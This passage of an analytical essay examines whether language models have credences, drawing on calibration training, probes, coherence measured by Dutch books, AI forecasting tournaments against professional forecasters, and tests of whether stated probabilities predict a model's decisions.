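Keeling and Street distinguish measuring a model's credences from eliciting useful probabilities from it. A company that wants to warn users about unreliable answers needs only useful probabilities. Researchers who want a model to be honest about its internal state need its reported probabilities to match that state, even when the state is a poor guide to the truth.

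The two stages of Band and colleagues' training illustrate the difference. In the first stage, they sampled many paragraphs from the model and had another model summarise them, expressing confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band as the answer to a music question, the summary would express about 90% confidence in that answer. Training on these summaries taught the model to report how often it already made a claim. The second stage rewarded the model for helping a reader predict the truth. If claims that appeared 90% of the time were right only 60% of the time, this stage would favour a statement of 60%, which would be more useful but a less accurate report of the original frequency.

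Bani-Harouni and colleagues think their training helps a model express information it already has. They trained a probe to predict from the original model's internal activity whether an answer was right. On trivia, the probe had a ranking score of 0.82, while the original model's stated confidence scored only 0.59. So the model contained a good deal of information about its likely errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

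This doesn't show that the information was a credence. The researchers fitted both the probe and the stated confidence to right and wrong answers, and the original model may never have used what the probe found. The probe also did badly on new subjects, with ranking scores of 0.54 on commonsense questions and 0.55 on medical ones, compared with 0.64 and 0.66 for the trained model. The trained model seems to rely on something more general than what the probe found, but that could have developed during training.

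Damani and colleagues also tested coherence, although their reward doesn't depend on it. They sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each different one. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 1, as they should be when only one answer can be right. On other datasets they were often above 1, though less so than for the model trained only on correctness. We would expect this if training fitted each number to the model's success rate. Accurate probabilities for rival answers can't add up to more than 1, so the coherence may come from accuracy alone and may be lost when the probabilities are inaccurate.

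*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation attributes it to them than when it attributes the same answer to the user. If a model's stated confidence measured only its credence in "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", it is hard to see why attribution should matter so much. People sometimes defend their own answers too, so the result doesn't rule out credences. But a single stated number then reflects both the model's confidence in the claim and who the conversation says made it.

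### Telling a learned report from an existing state

To find out what a trained model's numbers report, researchers need cases where its earlier confidence and its accuracy come apart. They could first measure a model's willingness to bet on its answers, using methods like Smolin and Wilder's. Suppose its bets are well calibrated in medicine, but in geography it bets as though it were 90% sure and is right only 60% of the time. The researchers then reward accurate stated confidence on medical questions alone and test the model on geography. There are several possible results:

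| Stated confidence in geography | Bets in geography | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | As if 90% sure | The words report the state behind the bets |
| 60% | As if 90% sure | The words draw on something else |
| 60% | As if 60% sure | Training changed the state behind both |

The first result would be the best evidence that training had taught the model to report a state it already had, even though it is the only result where the stated confidence is badly calibrated. The researchers would have to compare individual questions as well as averages, because a model that always said 90% would also match the first row.

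A second experiment could change what the model accepts as true. Researchers could train a model that already states well-calibrated confidence on Slocum and colleagues' documents about baking cakes at 450°F, without rewarding it for any statement about cakes. If the model's stated confidence depends only on the topic or style of the question, it should stay about the same. If it reflects how strongly the model accepts a claim, confidence in 450°F should rise, and it should rise most in the versions of the model that use this temperature most consistently when writing code for an oven.

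The experiment would need a control, because the model may have learned only to state more confidence in familiar phrases. The researchers could train another copy on documents that mention 450°F just as often but call it a mistake. If confidence rose as much in this copy, familiarity would explain the result. If it rose only in the copy whose documents presented the claim as true, and that copy also acted on the claim, we would have good evidence that the model's stated confidence reflects something like a credence. That copy's calibration would still have got worse, because it would be confident of a falsehood.

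## AI forecasters of events that have not yet happened

Training text can't contain the result of an election that hasn't taken place, so a language model that forecasts the election well can't have memorised the answer. AI systems are now about as good at such forecasts as the best people. But a forecaster can be calibrated across all the questions in a tournament and still give probabilities that contradict each other. Much of an AI system's skill may also come from parts other than its language model.

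### Tournament results

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments called FutureEval, in which developers' bots compete with each other and with professional forecasters. A typical leading bot searches the news and then asks one or more language models for a probability. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professional team had led by 20 points.

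In spring 2026, the professional forecasters led the bots by 1.25 points over 99 questions. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. This doesn't prove that the teams were equally good, and Metaculus warned against calling the result a tie.

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was in first place and AI held five of the top ten places. Preseen, an AI forecasting company that de Neufville works with, had come third in the spring Cup. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) listed the Cup among the contests in which AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters.

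The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result from July 2026, when several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

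### Calibration and the overall score

Tournament scores reward both calibration and resolution, so two forecasters with the same score can differ in calibration. Imagine two bots that forecast the same 1,000 questions, half of which turn out "yes". Each bot uses two probabilities equally often:

| Bot | Probabilities | How often those events happened | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
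|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Second | 67% and 33% | 85% and 15% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The second bot is better at telling which events will happen, but its probabilities are too close to 50%, which cancels this advantage in the Brier score. A tournament that reported only that score would rank the bots equally.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) applies the same decomposition to an AI agent's lead over a prediction market, where people trade contracts on events and the prices serve as probabilities:

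lead = (agent's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's calibration term − agent's calibration term)

If the market is close to perfectly calibrated, the agent can outperform it only through higher resolution. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared agents built on four models over 104 matches. The agents made similar predictions and none could beat the betting market, but they "diverge sharply in calibration".

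Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models without any search tools. They gave each model only the wording of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, about half of which were settled on or after 30 June 2025. On these later questions, a forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of "yes" would have had a Brier score of 0.216. That number is also the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition, so we can work out how each model's resolution compares with its calibration term:

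| Model | Brier score | Resolution minus calibration term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

The training data of these three models ended before the later questions were settled, although the date for Opus 4.1 is an estimate. The other three models had later cutoffs, so their training data may have included some of the answers. Opus 4.1 must have had a resolution of at least 0.033 on events whose outcomes were not in its training data. The smallest Qwen model must have been badly calibrated, because a calibration term of 0.018 or more means that its forecasts typically differed from the observed frequencies by at least 13 percentage points.

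Some of Opus 4.1's resolution may come from recognising types of question. If dramatic events rarely happen, a table listing one frequency for dramatic events and another for ordinary ones would also score better than forecasting the overall frequency every time. As with trivia, researchers would have to compare forecasts on questions of the same type to rule this out.

### Copying other forecasters

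A system that can search the web has another shortcut, which is to look up what other people expect to happen. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises this objection to the ForecastBench results and argues that nobody has checked whether the top systems forecast independently or merely aggregate market prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

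Crowd forecasts are often well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched the frequencies of events, although they were systematically biased in some important areas. A ten-line program that copied a market's price would therefore be roughly calibrated on new events and have good resolution. But it would have no credences about those events, because its success would come from the traders' knowledge.

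Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, but a bot may still find prices for similar questions elsewhere. Li and colleagues' models saw only the questions, so they couldn't look up such prices. Their results are much less impressive than the tournament bots', but easier to interpret as evidence about the models themselves.

### Calibrated forecasts that contradict each other

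Tournaments rarely ask about both an event and its negation. Suppose a bot answers 100 tournament questions such as "Will the bill pass?" Someone then puts the opposite question, "Will the bill fail to pass?", to a fresh copy of the bot each time, with these results:

| Tournament questions | Probability of the event | Events that happened | Probability of the negation | Negations that were true |
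|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 40 (80%) | 40% | 10 (20%) |
| 50 | 30% | 15 (30%) | 90% | 35 (70%) |

The bot is perfectly calibrated on the tournament questions and has some resolution, yet the probabilities it gives to each event and the event's negation add up to 1.2. A calibration test that also scored the negations would reveal the problem, because the bot's probabilities for the 100 events and their 100 negations average 60%, but exactly half of those 200 claims must be true.

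We could make the bot coherent by lowering all its probabilities by ten points. This would reduce its total squared error on every pair, whatever happened. For an event at 80% with its negation at 40%, the total would fall from 0.20 to 0.18 if the event happened and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it didn't. But the bot's calibration in the tournament would get worse, because the events it gave 70% after the change would happen 80% of the time.

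### Betting against language models

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar 2026) measures a model's incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The bot above gives an event 80% and its negation 40%, so a bettor could sell it half a unit of a bet on each at those prices. He would collect 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and pay out 0.5, since exactly one of the two claims is true, for a guaranteed profit of 0.1 per unit staked.

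The bettor's profit also equals the largest change to any one probability when we make the set coherent and keep that change as small as possible. A profit of 0.1 means that at least one probability has to move by ten percentage points or more.

The measure does not depend on outcomes, so researchers can apply it to events that are years away. Andrews and Sarkar asked about stock returns up to ten years ahead, for which nobody can yet calculate a calibration score.

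In their main experiment, they showed models the previous 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about 14 possible events the next day, such as the return falling within a certain range. They did this for 100 combinations of stock and date, asking each question in a separate session. The 15 models were five Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, two open-weight OpenAI models, and one model each from the Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

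The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in coherence.

Andrews and Sarkar then tested GPT-OSS-120B alone on questions with irrelevant remarks added, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the remarks made the model significantly less coherent, and some increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The most harmful were an expression of optimism and a statement that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%.

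If a remark pulls every answer towards 70%, the answers become less coherent. A model that would otherwise give an event 60% and its negation 40% might move each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%, giving 61% and 43%, which add up to 104%. A sensible forecaster could treat the user's gut feeling as weak evidence for the event, but would then lower the probability of the negation.

Random error doesn't explain most of the model's incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, so averaging the runs reduced the incoherence only a little. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated it. The model can evidently give coherent probabilities when it considers the events together, but it doesn't reliably give the same probabilities in separate sessions.

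Coherence, like calibration, is not sufficient for credence. A program could count how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range and report the shares as probabilities. These probabilities would be coherent, because shares of a single list always obey the laws of probability. If future returns followed the same pattern as past ones, the program would also be calibrated.

### Does incoherence rule out credences?

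If only coherent subjects had credences, people wouldn't have any. The person described earlier had a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. A bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.025 per unit staked against her, about 12 times the average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B. This comparison understates the model's coherence, because the model had to be coherent about 14 events rather than two, and adding events can never reduce the guaranteed profit.

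Incoherence this large is therefore evidence against a model's rationality, not against its having credences. As with the mislabelled thermometer, contradictory numbers would be irrational only if the model had credences.

But severe incoherence can make it unclear which credence a subject has. The average guaranteed profit against Mistral Small 3.2 was 0.199, which means that making its answers coherent would typically require moving some probability by about 20 points. If a model gives an event 60% under one wording and implies 40% under another, we need a reason to treat one number rather than the other as its credence. When the answers depend mostly on the wording, attributing a credence in the event to the model does little to help us predict what it will do next.

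A model's response to new evidence can also violate the norms of probability. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, various kinds of evidence before asking them questions. Genuine evidence for the right answer raised their confidence, as it should. Text about an unrelated question should have made no difference, but on science questions it lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 85% to 71%.

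The irrelevant text lowered the model's accuracy from 67% to 53%, and its confidence fell by almost exactly as much, so the drop in confidence doesn't look irrational. Similarly, someone taking a chemistry exam in a noisy room should be less confident that she has answered correctly, but her credence in a particular chemical claim needn't fall, because the noise is no evidence about chemistry. When a model states a single number, we can't tell from it whether the model is reporting confidence that it answered correctly or credence in the claim itself.

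### Predicting a model's decisions

Coherence among stated probabilities doesn't show that a model uses them. Smolin and Wilder's experiment tests more directly whether it does, because three of the 16 answers about each case were probability judgements and the other 13 were decisions. They used the number inferred from each type of answer to predict the other type.

Twelve of the decisions came in three equivalent forms. For example, the instructions for a patient who may have kidney disease could be:

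- order a test if the probability of disease is above 20%;
- treat a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary test;
- accept a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

A subject that maximises expected value should act in all three cases once its credence passes 20%. Smolin and Wilder illustrate the thresholds of three models, and the strongest of these, GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to doing this. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to order a test under an equivalent instruction. People who dislike risk do the same, so this doesn't show that the weaker models lack credences.

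In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the relationship between the inferred number and the decisions in two subjects, such as kidney disease and the werewolf game, and used it to predict decisions in a third. For the most capable models, the predictions still explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in decisions when the form of the instruction was new as well. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

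Calibration can't show whether a system's probabilities help explain what it does. Two systems could give the same perfectly calibrated probabilities of kidney disease, but one might order tests when the probability is high enough while the other orders them at random. Only the first system's probabilities would help explain its decisions.

A simple program could still pass part of the test by calculating a patient's risk from a formula and comparing it with whatever threshold the instructions implied. But that program would fail on the werewolf game, and nobody built the language models specifically for these tasks. Credences therefore explain good results across subjects better than they would explain good results in one subject. However, Smolin and Wilder's cases are single decisions about yes-or-no questions, so we don't yet know whether the same pattern holds when a model pursues a plan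 over many steps.

### Whose forecast is it?

Even if a model's probabilities guide its decisions, a different run of the same model may have different probabilities. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case. Answers usually predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. If these models have credences, some seem to belong to a particular run rather than to the model in general.

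Tournament bots combine many runs and often several models. According to its developer, GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, uses several search services, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, and combines forecasts from multiple runs. Cassi AI's system on ForecastBench generates sub-questions, searches for up-to-date information, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

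These additions, which developers call scaffolding, matter a great deal. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers in an autumn 2025 tournament and concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference when everyone uses leading models. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

Calibration, too, can belong to the whole arrangement rather than to any model in it. Suppose two models forecast the same events, and each has found a different clue. Each clue is favourable half the time, independently of the other. A model gives 70% if its own clue is favourable and 30% if it isn't, and the system announces the average:

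| Favourable clues | Share of events | Models' forecasts | Average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 70% and 70% | 70% | 90% |
| One | 50% | 70% and 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Neither | 25% | 30% and 30% | 30% | 10% |

Each model is perfectly calibrated. When the first gives 70%, for example, the event happens 90% of the time if the second clue is favourable and 50% of the time if it isn't. These cases are equally common, so the overall rate is 70%. But the average of the two models' forecasts is underconfident, because when models agree on the basis of different clues, the combined forecast should be more confident than either alone. The developers can fix this by replacing averages of 70% with 90% and averages of 30% with 10%. The system is then perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for each model. It now gives some forecasts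 of 90%, although neither model ever gives a probability above 70%.

That 90% can't be a report of either model's credence. It could be a credence of the whole system, but only if it has the right role in that system, and a tournament bot usually does nothing with its final number except submit it. A system would be a better candidate for having credences if it also used that number to place bets, decide when to look for more evidence and revise related forecasts. To learn about the credences of the individual models, researchers would have to give each model the same evidence and test its own probabilities and decisions.
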